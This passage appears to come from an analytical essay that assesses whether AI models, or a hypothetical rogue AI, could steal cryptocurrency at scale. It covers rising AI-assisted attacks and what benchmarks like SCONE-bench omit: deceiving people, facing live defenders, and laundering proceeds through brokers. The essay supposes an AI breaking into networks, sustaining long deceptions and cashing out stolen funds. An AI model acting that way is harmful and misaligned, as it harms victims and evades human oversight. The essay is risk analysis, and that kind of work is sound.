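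The hackers who robbed Binance spent months getting into its network. If a model can do part of that work in a day for a few hundred dollars, cost is no longer much of an obstacle to trying.

AI is already making ordinary attacks more common. In September 2026, officials had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the record number of security fixes. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency's evidence concerns people using AI, but a rogue AI could look for the same kinds of weakness in neglected systems.

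### What the tests leave out

SCONE-bench excluded attacks that depended on deceiving people or stealing private keys, the methods North Korea used in most of its largest thefts. The Zero Energy test involved no job interviews or fake video calls either. An AI may well be good at these, but the tests don't show whether it could keep up a deception for months while also breaking into a network.

The lack of active defenders matters most for a large theft, because staff may notice the theft while it is happening, as they did at Binance. A model that can take over an unwatched network in 15 hours might fail if someone noticed it in the first hour.

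The largest gap in these tests is cashing out. None of them required a model to find a broker, get paid and spend the money before someone traced it. SCONE-bench did require the models to exchange stolen tokens for the ledger's main currency, so its results include some of the loss from selling quickly. But the test ended there, and the coins were simulated, so no issuer would freeze them and no exchange would question them.

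The brokers' cut in the scenarios is therefore a guess, and raising it from 10% to 50% nearly halves the result. Researchers could simulate freezes and falling prices fairly well, but they would find it much harder to simulate how a real broker would treat an unknown seller.
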